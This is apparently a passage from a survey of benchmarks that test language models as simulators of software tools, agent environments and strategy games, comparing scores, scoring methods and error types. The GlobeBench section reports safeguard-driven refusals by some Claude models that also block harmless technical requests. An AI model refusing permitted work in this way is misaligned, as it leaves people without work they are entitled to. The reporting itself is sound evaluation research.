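The breakdown by type of experiment resembles what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.6 was exactly right in 22% of cases on boiling tasks, 13% on freezing and 37% on melting, compared with 69% on finding objects. It also reached 83% on tasks with a thermometer, but many steps in those tasks involve opening doors and walking between rooms, which are easy to predict. Unrounded scores like 12.5% and 22.2% suggest that some categories contain fewer than ten cases, so the differences between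 categories are rough.

On questions about animals' lifespans, the same model had no exact matches, but its predictions had a word-overlap score of 61%, so some may have been right in substance. On boiling tasks the overlap was 33%, which is harder to explain by differences in phrasing.

Models do much better when the prompt supplies complete rules and the answer is a list of facts, so they don't have to imitate a particular writing style. In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested next-state prediction on 35 such games. In six of them, including versions of Reversi and Bomberman, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted between 80% and 100% of the next states exactly, while Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, predicted between 0% and 35%. In one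 game, Llama's predicted states overlapped with the real ones by about 95% on average, but only one in ten was entirely correct.

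## Single-step accuracy with software tools and long histories

A tool's source code determines exactly what a call to it will do, so the code can describe an environment at least as completely as rules describe a game. EnvSimBench (Liu et al., May 2026) puts that code and the full current state in the prompt, so the model has nearly everything it needs to work out the result.

### Tool calls with the code in the prompt

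The 400 samples come from 167 software environments, such as a fund manager's records or a phone login service. The call changes nothing in 100 samples, makes one or two changes in 50, three to six in 200, and seven to twelve in 50. Marking a task as finished and recording the time counts as two changes.

Liu and colleagues ran seven models with step-by-step reasoning off and then on. The table shows Config Match, the percentage of calls for which the model got the new state exactly right.

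| Model | Nothing changes | Something changes | Something changes, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 17.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 10.0 | 19.0 |

When nothing changed, the models almost always correctly returned an empty list. In Wang and colleagues' text games, GPT-4 got at most 73.9% of such steps right with the same kind of output. Some of the improvement may only reflect a tendency to return empty lists, which were also a common wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found that many models reported no change on calls with five or more changes.

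When the state changed, every model got less than a quarter of the calls right. Without reasoning, the models scored between 32.5% and 42.3% overall, compared with 25% for copying the current state. Their lift, the share of the gap between copying and a perfect score that they closed, was between 10% and 23%.

Reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's score but changed the other six models' scores by less than three points. Such small changes are surprising for a task that consists of tracing code. Liu and colleagues report the reasoning results only for these broad groups, so an improvement on one kind of call could offset a decline on another.

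### Accuracy by number of changes

Config Match fell sharply as the number of changes grew. Because some of the original groups were small, Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven models when run without reasoning.

| Changes made by the call | Original benchmark, % (samples) | Larger set, % |
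|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–72 (25) | 53–81 |
| 2 | 8–28 (25) | 22–39 |
| 3 | 24–36 (50) | 0–30 |
| 4 | 6–30 (50) | 11–19 |
| 5 | 0–4 (50) | 1–6 |
| 6 | 0–8 (50) | 3–9 |
| 7 | 6–50 (16) | 6–24 |
| 8 to 12 | 3–21 (34) | 0–6 |

Scores fall on longer lists partly because one mistake fails the whole call, but this effect is too small to explain the whole drop. In the larger set, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 81% of single changes right. If it made independent errors at that rate, it would get all five changes in a call right about 35% of the time (0.81⁵), but it did so only 5% of the time. Calls that make more changes must therefore tend to include harder changes.

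The partial recovery at seven changes supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues looked at the calls with seven or more changes that at least one model got right, and nearly all of them repeated a simple pattern. One call, which six models got right, made ten changes by blocking a rental property for ten consecutive days. Another overwrote every field of a single reservation with values given in the call. A password check that involves three different records makes only five changes, but the model has to work out each one separately. The number of changes is therefore a rough proxy for how many different things the model has to work out.

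The original benchmark had only four calls that made twelve changes, so each one could move the score for that group by 25 points. The larger set confirms the main result. Gemini's score falls from 81% (95% interval 72% to 88%) to 5% (2% to 10%), and sampling error can't explain a drop that large.

### Clock times in the correct answer

Some calls were impossible to get right because, like the password check, they write the current time into a record. Some tools also build the name of a new record from the time, so a model can fill in the whole record correctly and still fail because it can't guess the name.

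GPT-5.4 failed 202 of the 250 calls with three or more changes, and about 57 of those failures involved a value that existed only at run time. Excluding those calls would raise its score on the group only from 19% to about 25%, so most of the failures have some other cause.

Liu and colleagues did not make this count for calls with one or two changes, where it might matter more. One of their two-change samples marks a task as completed and records the completion time, which no model could have predicted, so no model could have passed it. If many two-change calls record a time, these unpredictable values could explain much of the drop in accuracy from one change to two.

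A timestamp that is off by a few seconds would rarely affect a plan, so Config Match is too strict on these calls for judging planning, and the rate of harmful errors is lower than the table suggests. It would still be high, because the models often left out whole records that the call should have created.

### Terminals, screens and search results

In most real settings, an agent can't see the environment's code or full state, only the record of what has happened so far. AgentWorldBench (June 2026), the benchmark in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, tests prediction under these conditions. The Qwen Team had five strong models work as agents on tasks from published benchmarks and saved what the real environments returned. The average history ranges from about 13,000 tokens (pieces of words) for command-line sessions to 59,000 for tool use, where the prompt must also define every tool.

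The table shows the four highest-scoring general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scores between Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Kind of environment | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and data services | 70.1 | 69.9 | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| Software engineering | 66.3 | 64.6 | 64.1 | 59.1 |
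| Command line | 53.7 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| Web search | 37.3 | 29.3 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| Desktop computer | 68.6 | 70.2 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Android phone | 60.0 | 61.7 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Web browser | 51.8 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 52.8 |
| Average | 58.3 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 54.6 |

These are average marks from a judge model, so they can't be compared with the pass rates of the other benchmarks. A score of 58 means the average mark was about 3.3 out of 5, not that 58% of the predictions were right.

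The differences between the leading models are small, and newer models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored below its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, entirely because of a 15-point drop on tools and data services. It averaged about a point higher on the other six kinds of environment. The Qwen Team doesn't explain the drop.

Search was the hardest environment for all 14 general-purpose models in the test. To predict search results, a model has to know which pages the search engine would find that day and what is written on them. Very little of that is in the prompt, and more careful reasoning can't supply it. This is less of a problem for planning than it looks from the scores, because a search rarely changes anything, so an agent can usually run the search instead of predicting its results.

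Factuality was the weakest of the five qualities the judge marks, whichever of the three judge models the Qwen Team used. Format and consistency were the strongest. A typical prediction therefore looked like real output and fitted the conversation but got facts wrong.

AgentWorldBench is less informative about how well models predict changes. The Qwen Team do not score static and dynamic steps separately, and their main results include no baseline that copies the previous observation. A tap on a phone or web page often alters only a small part of the screen, so repeating the previous screen might score fairly well. The team reduced this problem by favouring harder steps in those environments over simple ones such as typing into a text box.

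### Twenty models on long histories

Saban and colleagues at Patronus AI released GlobeBench in October 2026 with a stricter scoring rule. It has 1,632 items from five areas: code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and customer-service dialogue. The correct answer to each item comes from running its final action. The median prompt is about 27,000 tokens long, and the longest is about 132,000.

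Each item tests one of 19 skills, such as whether a value stays the same until something overwrites it, or whether a failed batch of operations undoes the steps that succeeded. A program first checks the answer's values, structure and error type. A language model then judges only what the program can't, such as a game outcome worded differently. Each answer either passes or fails.

The table lists the six highest scorers and the three other models that refused many items.

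| Model | Passed, % of all items | Refused, % | Passed, % of items not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.6 | 0 | 49.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 28.1 | 0 | 28.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 25.3 | 0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2 | 0 | 25.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 21.6 | 40.9 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.9 | 64.0 | 44.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7.3 | 80.2 | 36.8 |

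No model solved 631 of the items, and all twenty models solved only four. The average pass rate was 19.7%.

The refusals came from Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks, which also block some harmless technical requests. Saban and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, since a simulator that won't answer is useless to an agent. This is reasonable for choosing a simulator today, but the resulting score is a poor measure of how well the model predicts. The last column isn't a reliable measure of this either, because the items a model answered may have been easier than the ones it refused.

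Games give a fairer comparison for Claude Fable 5.1, which refused only 11 of the 334 game items. It passed 50.6% of the 334, close to GPT-6 Astra's 53.0%. Grok 4.6, second in the overall ranking, passed 35.3%. Refusals therefore probably explain part of GPT-6 Astra's much larger lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on all items together.

### Long audits

At least 945 of the benchmark's items, or 58%, are what Saban and colleagues call synthetic long-horizon audits. For each one, a program generates a history of up to 1,680 turns and ends it by asking for a long report on the state that has built up.

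One kind of audit uses an access-control system that allows a request only if its sponsors have enough votes between them. The number of votes depends on a value called a capability. In the example that Saban and colleagues print, one resource's capability is set or changed 49 times over 720 turns, and no response ever shows it. The model has to work out the current value from those changes, then use it to decide whether to allow each request.

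GPT-6 Astra passed 56 of the 76 audits of this kind, and the other 19 models passed a combined four. Astra did better mostly because it kept track of the capability. It had the exact value for 84% of the requests, compared with 2% to 8% for four of the strongest other models. Those four usually applied the voting formula correctly to the wrong value.

One wrong value fails the whole audit, so the pass rate falls much faster than the accuracy on each value. In another kind of audit, the model reports account balances after a long series of transactions. In one case, GPT-5.5 gave a balance as −95 instead of −94, which also made a total wrong. The other 88 fields were correct, but the audit counted as a failure. On these audits, GPT-5.5 and three other strong models got between 74% and 93% of the balances right. If an audit asked for ten balances and errors were independent, a model with 93%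 accuracy would get all ten right 48% of the time, and a model with 74% accuracy 5% of the time.

Some failures were admissions that the task was too hard. On 357 of the hardest audits, GPT-6 Sol declined to answer 285 times, in one case writing that it could not reliably compute the result from the history. A planner could use such a warning, but it is scored the same as a confident wrong answer.

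Most of GPT-6 Astra's lead over Grok 4.6 also comes from the audits. Astra passed 350 more items than Grok, and 272 of those came from a group of 952 items, almost all of them audits. On the other 680 items, Astra passed 72% and Grok passed 61%.

### Changes to objects that the action doesn't name

Saban and colleagues label most items with an *impact radius*, which records how far the action's effects reach. An L0 action changes nothing. An L1 action changes one object that it names, and an L2 action changes two or more objects that it names. An L3 action changes at least one object that it doesn't name. Ordering the depot would be L3, because the order names only the depot but also reduces the ore.

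Success averaged over the twenty models was 43.5% at L0 and 5.1% at L3. Saban and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as actions affect more of the environment. Their appendix gives reason to doubt this, because they measured the radius of only some items, by comparing the state before and after the action. For the others, the program that generated the item assigned the level, and it assigned L3 to every long audit.

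| Impact radius | All items, mean success % (items) | Measured items only, mean success % (items) |
|---|---|---|
| L0: nothing changes | 43.5 (552) | 43.5 (552) |
| L1: one named object changes | 27.1 (33) | 49.2 (18) |
| L2: several named objects change | 27.5 (59) | 36.9 (44) |
| L3: an unnamed object changes | 5.1 (977) | 51.9 (24) |

Among the measured items, success doesn't fall as the radius grows. The models did best at L3, but that level has only 24 items, too few to show that side effects are easy to predict. The 5.1%, however, almost entirely reflects performance on long audits, so it is a poor estimate of how often a model would miss the ore when someone orders a depot. EnvSimBench gives better evidence that changes are hard to predict, because Liu and colleagues counted the changes in every sample.

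L0 items also test something different from the static calls in EnvSimBench, where the models only had to report that nothing changed and almost always succeeded. On an L0 item, the action might read a record or run a calculation, and the model has to produce the output. The output can depend on everything that happened earlier, so a model can fail even when the state doesn't change.

### Distance back in the history

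The other label is *reach-back*, the number of turns between the final action and the earlier event that the answer depends on. Mean success was 42.3% for items with a reach-back of up to 40 turns and 11.4% for items with a longer reach-back. All twenty models did worse on the items with a longer reach-back.

| Reach-back in turns | Items | Mean success, % |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4 | 160 | 44.8 |
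| 5 to 16 | 144 | 36.6 |
| 17 to 40 | 104 | 46.2 |
| 41 to 80 | 47 | 10.2 |
| more than 80 | 1,145 | 11.5 |

Success stays roughly level up to a distance of 40 turns, drops abruptly and then stays level again. The kind of item also changes at about 40 turns, from mostly questions about one fact to mostly audits. This change fits the pattern better than simple forgetting, which should make success fall gradually with distance.

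Saban and colleagues tested this by comparing long and short items generated from the same template, which fixes the kind of history and the kind of question. The gap disappeared. The long items scored 1.8 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 1.6 points lower to 5.2 points higher. Among the L0 items, success was also about the same for long reach-back (45.7%) as for short (42.6%).

For this reason they neither treat distance as the cause of the fall nor rule it out. Only 21 of the 62 templates produced both long and short items, and nearly all of their long items reach back no more than about 300 turns. The audits that reach back 720 turns or more have no short versions for comparison. The evidence suggests that models can look up a fact from 200 turns ago about as well as one from 10 turns ago, but have much more trouble combining hundreds of small updates into a value that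 the history never states. An agent that needs reliable forecasts could therefore read the current value from the real system whenever possible, so that the simulator doesn't have to do the long calculation.

### How far to trust the three benchmarks

The answers in GlobeBench seem sound. Saban and colleagues wrote a second version of the access-control rules, and it reproduced the correct answers to all 76 access-control audits. Six people with computer science degrees also rated the correct answers for 200 items and found few faults, although few of the items that all six rated were long audits.

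It is less clear how well the items represent real software. For 955 of the 1,632 items, the environment is a small simulator that Saban and colleagues wrote, with rules such as the voting formula above. A model can't have memorised these invented rules, but a real company's software would rarely change a value 49 times without displaying it, and an agent would rarely need a full audit to choose its next action. The remaining items draw more on existing software and public test environments, and are closer to what a planner would ask.

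All three teams also train simulators, so they have some interest in showing that general-purpose models fall short. Liu and colleagues' small trained model beat all seven general-purpose models on EnvSimBench, with an overall Config Match of 45.3%, and the Qwen Team's larger one came first on AgentWorldBench, half a point ahead of GPT-5.4. Patronus AI's model finished 19th out of 20 on GlobeBench, so the company did not benefit from its choice of items. The correct answers in all three benchmarks come from running real code or real environments, which leaves less room for bias than handwritten answers would.

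These scores go out of date quickly. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, passed 25.2% of GlobeBench, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, passed 49.6%. The tables for all three benchmarks predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the successors of two models in the GlobeBench test. The seven models tested on EnvSimBench are older still, and Liu and colleagues have not reported how GPT-6 Astra does when given the state and the code.

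## Resources, units and hidden opponents in strategy games

Unlike most software, a real-time strategy game keeps changing even when the player does nothing, and an opponent acts at the same time. In StarCraft II, each side gathers minerals and gas, spends them on buildings and soldiers, and tries to destroy the other's base. Each building or unit takes a fixed time to finish. Soldiers move at different speeds and lose health in fights, and the player cannot see most of what the opponent does.

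Zhang and colleagues give a recorded example of how much a 5-second forecast has to cover. The player has 280 minerals and orders a tank, a worker and a marine. Meanwhile, an attacking soldier falls from full health to 21%, another disappears from the player's list, presumably killed, and three enemy units come into view.

### Turning the game into text

Zhang and colleagues convert what the player can see into text with five modules:

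- *Info* gives the clock, minerals, gas, income rates and supply (room for more units).
- *Queue* lists everything under construction or in training, with the percentage complete.
- *My Units* gives each unit's position, health and current activity.
- *My Structures* does the same for buildings.
- *Visible Hostiles* lists the enemy units and buildings in view, along with buildings the player saw earlier and can no longer see.

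The simulator receives this text and every order the player gives in the next 5 seconds, but none of the opponent's orders. It must write the complete observation for the end of those 5 seconds. The text leaves out some details that affect fights, such as how soon a weapon can fire again.

The 6,579 test samples come from about ten games between a scripted player and the game's built-in opponent, with both sides playing the same faction on one flat map. The samples start one second apart and so overlap heavily. A difference of 0.01 between two scores is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

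### Measuring errors in resources and positions

For resources, Zhang and colleagues use the *symmetric mean absolute percentage error*, or SMAPE. It divides the size of the error by the average of the true value y and the predicted value ŷ, then averages the result over all samples:

SMAPE = mean of |y − ŷ| / ((|y| + |ŷ|) / 2)

In the depot example, the base has 70 ore after 5 seconds, and a simulator that copies the starting state predicts 120. The score is the error, 50, divided by the average of the two values, 95, which is about 0.53. A simulator that leaves out the income predicts 20, which is also off by 50, but the average is now 45, so it scores 1.11. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2.

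An error of 50 matters much less to a rich player. If the base had 1,070 ore and the simulator predicted 1,120, the score would be only 0.05. This scoring suits planning, because a player with little money is most likely to misjudge whether the next purchase is possible.

For positions, the measure is the *augmented Wasserstein distance*, or AWD. A program pairs each predicted unit with a real unit of the same type, choosing the pairs that give the lowest total cost. Each pair costs the distance between the two positions. A real unit that the simulator missed, or a predicted unit that doesn't exist, costs a fixed penalty of 90.5, the length of the map's diagonal:

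AWD = (total distance between pairs + 90.5 × unpaired units) / (M + N)

M is the number of real units and N is the number of predicted ones. If a player has nine soldiers and the simulator places all nine perfectly but adds a tenth that doesn't exist, the AWD is 90.5/(9 + 10), or about 4.8. The score would be about the same if the simulator placed each of the nine soldiers 9.5 squares from its true position and added none.

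### Prompted models against a copy

Zhang and colleagues tested two open models zero-shot, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B. They compared them with the copy baseline and with StarWM, a version of Qwen3-8B that they fine-tuned on about 50,000 recorded transitions. Lower is better in every row except the queue row.

| What is predicted | Copy | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | StarWM (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
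| Minerals (SMAPE) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Gas (SMAPE) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Mineral income rate (SMAPE) | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Tasks in the queue (F1, higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Progress of tasks (percentage points) | 24.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 | 0.4 |
| Own units' health (percentage points) | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Own unit positions (AWD) | 13.9 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 6.0 |
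| Own building positions (AWD) | 2.8 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Own units and buildings, averaged (AWD) | 8.4 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| Enemy units' health (percentage points) | 9.2 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Enemy units and buildings (AWD) | 16.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 18.1 |

The prompted models predicted minerals no better than simply copying the current count. An error of 0.49 is about what a simulator would get by predicting 165 minerals when the real total is 100. StarWM's error of 0.19 corresponds to predicting about 121.

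The prompted models also did worse than copying on the average for the player's own units and buildings, almost entirely because of the buildings. On units alone, the 32B model did slightly better than copying. Buildings rarely move, so almost all the error on them comes from missing, invented or wrongly named buildings. For a base with 20 buildings, the 32B model's score corresponds to nearly three such mistakes per forecast, compared with about one for copying.

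Formatting errors don't explain these results. The scores include only the predictions a program could read, which were 96.4% of the 8B model's, 97.5% of the 32B model's and 99.4% of StarWM's.

### Did the models lack the rules?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models lack prior knowledge of the game's "specific physical laws", but their prompt supplies many of the rules. It gives a formula for the change in minerals (the income rate times 5 seconds, minus the cost of new orders) and similar formulas for supply, task progress and movement. It also describes how combat and visibility work, and tells the model to leave everything else unchanged.

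But the formulas refer to numbers that the prompt leaves out, including unit prices, build times, speeds and damage rates. In the recorded moment above, the player earns 2,575 minerals a minute, or about 215 in 5 seconds. The tank costs 150 minerals, and the worker and the marine cost 50 each. With these prices, a simulator would predict 280 + 215 − 250 = 245, close to the real total of 230. A partial calculation can score much worse than copying the current total of 280. Adding the income without subtracting the costs would predict 495, for an error of 0.73, compared with 0.20 for the copy.

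The missing prices would have been easy to add to the simulator's prompt, since the prompt for the model that plays the game already lists some of them, including 100 minerals for a supply depot. StarCraft II is an old and well-documented game, so the models may have seen the prices in training, but recalling them and using them correctly in the middle of a long forecast is harder than reading them from a list.

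A lack of exact numbers, such as build times, probably explains much of the prompted models' error on minerals and task progress. StarWM predicted progress to within half a percentage point, so build times are regular enough to learn almost exactly. The prompted models were off by 24 to 27 points, about as much as if they had copied the current state forward unchanged. This suggests they hardly used build times.

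But they can't explain the errors on buildings, because a simulator can copy a finished building without knowing its price. They don't explain the errors on the income rate either. The prompt says to adjust the rate in proportion to the number of workers, and that number seldom changes much in 5 seconds. Yet the 32B model's error was 0.73, six times the error from copying the current rate unchanged. Both kinds of error look like failures to carry information from a long prompt into a long answer.

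The models may also have had to write each total without first working through the arithmetic. The sample prompt ends with an instruction that turns off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning, and the offline test may have used that setting throughout.

Chen and colleagues tested more directly what rules contribute. They wrote six small simulated worlds, including a leaking space station and a town facing an outbreak, and asked eight models released in 2026 to predict how each world would develop, without feedback. One version of the prompt set out the rules in detail, while the other described the same processes in general terms and left out some of the numbers.

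With detailed rules, five of the eight models scored an F1 between 0.56 and 0.72 on the fields that changed, and the other three scored between 0.24 and 0.44. With general descriptions, all eight fell to between 0.03 and 0.15. They were better at predicting which rules would take effect, with an F1 of 0.28 to 0.50. So models given only a description could often predict what would happen, but not the resulting values. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the descriptions left out numbers needed to calculate those values.

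Giving a model the complete rules does not guarantee accurate predictions. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Gemini 2.5 Pro exactly predicted 95.6% of next states across 35 games when given the full formal rules, while Llama 3.3 70B predicted 31.3%. The models that Liu and colleagues tested had the code of each software tool but still got fewer than a quarter of the state-changing calls right.

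The lack of rules is therefore part of the explanation, but we can't tell from the StarCraft II test how large a part. Finding out would take another run with prices and build times in the prompt and reasoning switched on, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. They also didn't test a frontier model. The 32B model did better than the 8B on some measures and much worse on others, so there is no clear trend to extrapolate to larger models.

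### Predicting an enemy out of sight

The last row of the table has a different pattern. Training greatly improved the forecasts of the player's own side, but on enemy positions the trained model did worse than the copy and both untrained models.

The recorded moment shows why the task is difficult. At the start, the player can see two enemy aircraft and an enemy worker. Five seconds later, the player can see the same two aircraft, a different worker, a marine and another aircraft. The starting text contains no information about where those last three were.

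When its own units moved into unseen territory, StarWM sometimes predicted enemies there. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this is a reasonable expectation near a hostile base, but the measure counts each wrong guess as an invented unit. The size of the penalty shows when a guess is worth making. If the enemy soldier is there, listing it saves 90.5 minus the error in its position. If it isn't, listing it costs 90.5. Leaving aside the small effect on the denominator, a simulator should list an unseen soldier only when

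p > 90.5 / (181 − d)

where p is the probability that the soldier is there and d is the expected position error. With d = 0 the threshold is 50%, and with an error of 30 squares it is about 60%. Many guesses about unseen enemies fall short of that. A model trained to write likely observations may still include them, because a realistic observation near an enemy base usually contains some enemies. A copy never adds any, which gives it an advantage on this measure that says little about its value to a planner.

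When Zhang and colleagues trained a version that also saw two earlier observations, enemy AWD improved only slightly, from 18.1 to 17.9, and was still worse than the copy's 16.1. On a larger map with a weaker opponent, neither of which had appeared in training, StarWM still beat the copy on minerals (0.28 against 0.66) but lost by more on enemy positions (22.0 against 18.2). A version trained to predict 10 seconds ahead also beat the copy on minerals (0.28 against 0.58) and lost to it on enemy positions (23.1 against 21.6).

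StarWM forecast health most accurately for enemy units it could match to real ones, and the two prompted models also beat the copy on this measure. Language models therefore seem able to predict, to some extent, how a visible fight will go. Agents that consulted StarWM won more matches than agents without it, despite its errors about hidden enemies.

### A team battle game

Sui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What-If Analysis of LLMs*, ran a similar test on Honor of Kings, a team game in which players control individual heroes and try to destroy the other side's base. Their data come from human matches, and the state includes only what the player's own team can see. The model receives the state and the player's action and predicts changes to heroes, towers, minions (groups of computer-controlled soldiers) and the dragons that teams fight over. The prompt includes almost no rules.

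The table shows accuracy on 1,476 general cases and on 452 hard cases in which all four parts changed.

| Model | General cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on the game | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the game | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Training raised accuracy a great deal, as it did in StarCraft II. The untrained models' scores are hard to interpret because Sui and colleagues give no simple baseline. Every case includes at least one change, so predicting no change would always be wrong. But a tower changed in 92% of the general cases, so a forecaster that always predicted damage to a tower might do fairly well.

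DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than the other untrained models, had the lowest score on the general cases but did best of them on the hard ones. This may be because it predicted more changes in every case. The scoring penalises unnecessary predictions, so this would lower its score when little happened and raise it when a lot did.

### Frontier models in Freeciv

For stronger models, the closest evidence comes from *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a slower game, Freeciv. In this open-source, turn-based game, civilizations build cities, trade, do research and fight. *CivWorldBench* tests eleven models with reasoning on. Each prompt contains three snapshots of the game, usually 40 turns apart, a summary of events and each civilization's current policies. The model forecasts eleven quantities, in areas such as the economy, military strength and technology, at two later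 points in the game. It gives a range for most of them, so it can express uncertainty.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the effect of a change. They took a saved game, edited one thing, such as the money in a treasury, and ran the edited and unedited versions forward. The true effect is the difference between the two runs. The *capture* score measures how close the predicted effects d̂ come to the real effects d:

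capture = 1 − (sum of |d̂ − d|) / (sum of |d|)

A model that predicts no effect scores zero. Extending the current trend also scores zero in the table's first column, as does guessing in the last two. In these tests, the models' input includes every civilization's cities and armies, but not the personality traits that shape how the civilizations behave.

| | Quantities | Size of effects (capture) | Direction of effects | Rivals' traits |
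|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.25 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | −0.35 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | −0.60 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

All eleven frontier models predicted quantities in a strategy game better than a simple trend baseline. However, all eleven had negative capture scores, meaning their estimates of an edit's effect were worse than assuming no effect. Ten of the eleven predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but they often got the size badly wrong. They also changed their forecasts about as much after placebo edits, which had little or no effect on the game, as after real ones. Chance events in the game add noise to the real effects, but noise alone can't give a negative score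 to a model that predicts no effect.

This matters more for planning than forecasts of quantities do, because a planner has to compare actions. A simulator can predict a civilization's growth well for the next 40 turns and still overstate how much an extra 100 gold would add to that growth. However, the edits in Freeciv aren't ordinary player moves, and models may be better at judging the effects of familiar actions such as building a city.

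The traits column is the closest this test comes to measuring how well models judge an opponent's intentions. The models had to rank civilizations by qualities such as aggression and interest in trade. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at 0.23, while GLM-5.3, which forecast quantities best, did no better than guessing. The best possible score is only 0.66 because even a well-informed observer has weak evidence for these traits.

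GPT-5.6 Sol improved on every measure when it had a manual and tools, and this was the only set-up whose estimates of effects were more accurate than assuming no effect. This fits the idea that missing rules hold models back. But the manual combined the engine's rules with patterns that Li and colleagues had found in 447 other game worlds, so the gain can't be credited to the rules alone.

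## The kinds of error and how to detect them

Accuracy scores show how often a simulator fails but not how. A wrong forecast of the ore count, an invented soldier and a reply in the wrong format can all score zero. The first two would mislead a planner, but a few lines of code might fix the format.

Saban and colleagues sorted 22,431 failed GlobeBench answers by comparing each one with the correct answer. At least one value was wrong in 53% of them. Another 23% had missing or extra fields but no wrong values. The remaining 24%, such as game results written as sentences, had no fields to compare. These categories don't identify the cause of an error. For example, a wrong account balance could come from an addition mistake or from a payment that the model overlooked.

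The table below sorts errors by cause where the evidence allows. Its last column uses the depot example, in which the base should have 70 ore after 5 seconds.

| Type | What goes wrong | In the depot example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed side effect | The simulator updates what the action names but not what depends on it | The depot appears, but its price never comes off the ore, which reaches 170 |
| Invention | It adds an object, rule or obstacle that the environment doesn't have | The game refuses the order because of a limit on depots that doesn't exist |
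| Wrong total | It uses the right quantities but adds or counts them wrongly | 120 − 100 + 50 comes out as 80 |
| Lost hidden state | It starts from the wrong value of something the history never states | It works out from the log that the base had 110 ore, and predicts 60 |
| Correct reply, wrong state | The message is right but the records behind it are wrong | "Depot ordered" appears, but the ore is still 120 |
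| Format error | The content is right but the form is wrong | "Minerals: 70" appears instead of "ore: 70" |

One prediction can contain several of these errors.

### Missed side effects

One EnvSimBench call records the return of a piece of equipment by updating four fields and adding an entry to a log. Liu and colleagues report that five of six models left out the log entry. The sixth, GPT-5.4, got all four fields right and added the entry, but under the wrong name. The tool generates that name when it runs, so no model could have predicted it.

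The omission is typical. When a failed call had three or more changes and should have created new items, the models left out new items in 68% to 79% of cases, far more often than they left out changes to existing items. One likely reason is that an existing field is in the prompt, which can remind the model to update it, while a new log entry appears only as an instruction in the code and isn't mentioned in the call.

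Models can sometimes predict side effects that they otherwise leave out. In Wang and colleagues' text games, GPT-4 predicted such effects when the prompt asked only about the environment.

A good check therefore covers things that the action doesn't name. GlobeBench has 32 items of this kind, in which an earlier action changes something and the final action reads a record that the change should have affected. The twenty models passed 38% of them on average, and GPT-6 Astra passed 26 of the 32. For the depot, this means ordering it and then checking how much ore is left, because checking only whether the depot is under construction would miss the error.

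### Invented entities, rules and obstacles

Another EnvSimBench call marks a task as completed. The state in the prompt listed the task as "in progress" with no completion time, and the real tool accepted the call. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error on the grounds that the task was "already completed". Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that an unfinished dependency would block the call, and MiniMax-M2.7 predicted that the tool would not find the task.

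None of the three obstacles existed. Liu and colleagues think the model's general knowledge of task-management software, which often blocks completing a task twice, overrode the facts in the prompt. The answers varied, which fits this explanation, since each is a check that some real task manager might make.

The same thing happened with a call that submitted three wildlife sightings. The tool accepted all of them, but four of the six models described by Liu and colleagues rejected them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 all called ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 invalid. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected the sightings as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart.

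Models also invent objects. When a call asked for an analysis of one Japanese stock, Toyota, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it had analysed two stocks and included a full set of made-up figures for Sony. Comparing either the reply or the predicted records with the call would have exposed the mistake, but comparing them with each other would not, because they agreed.
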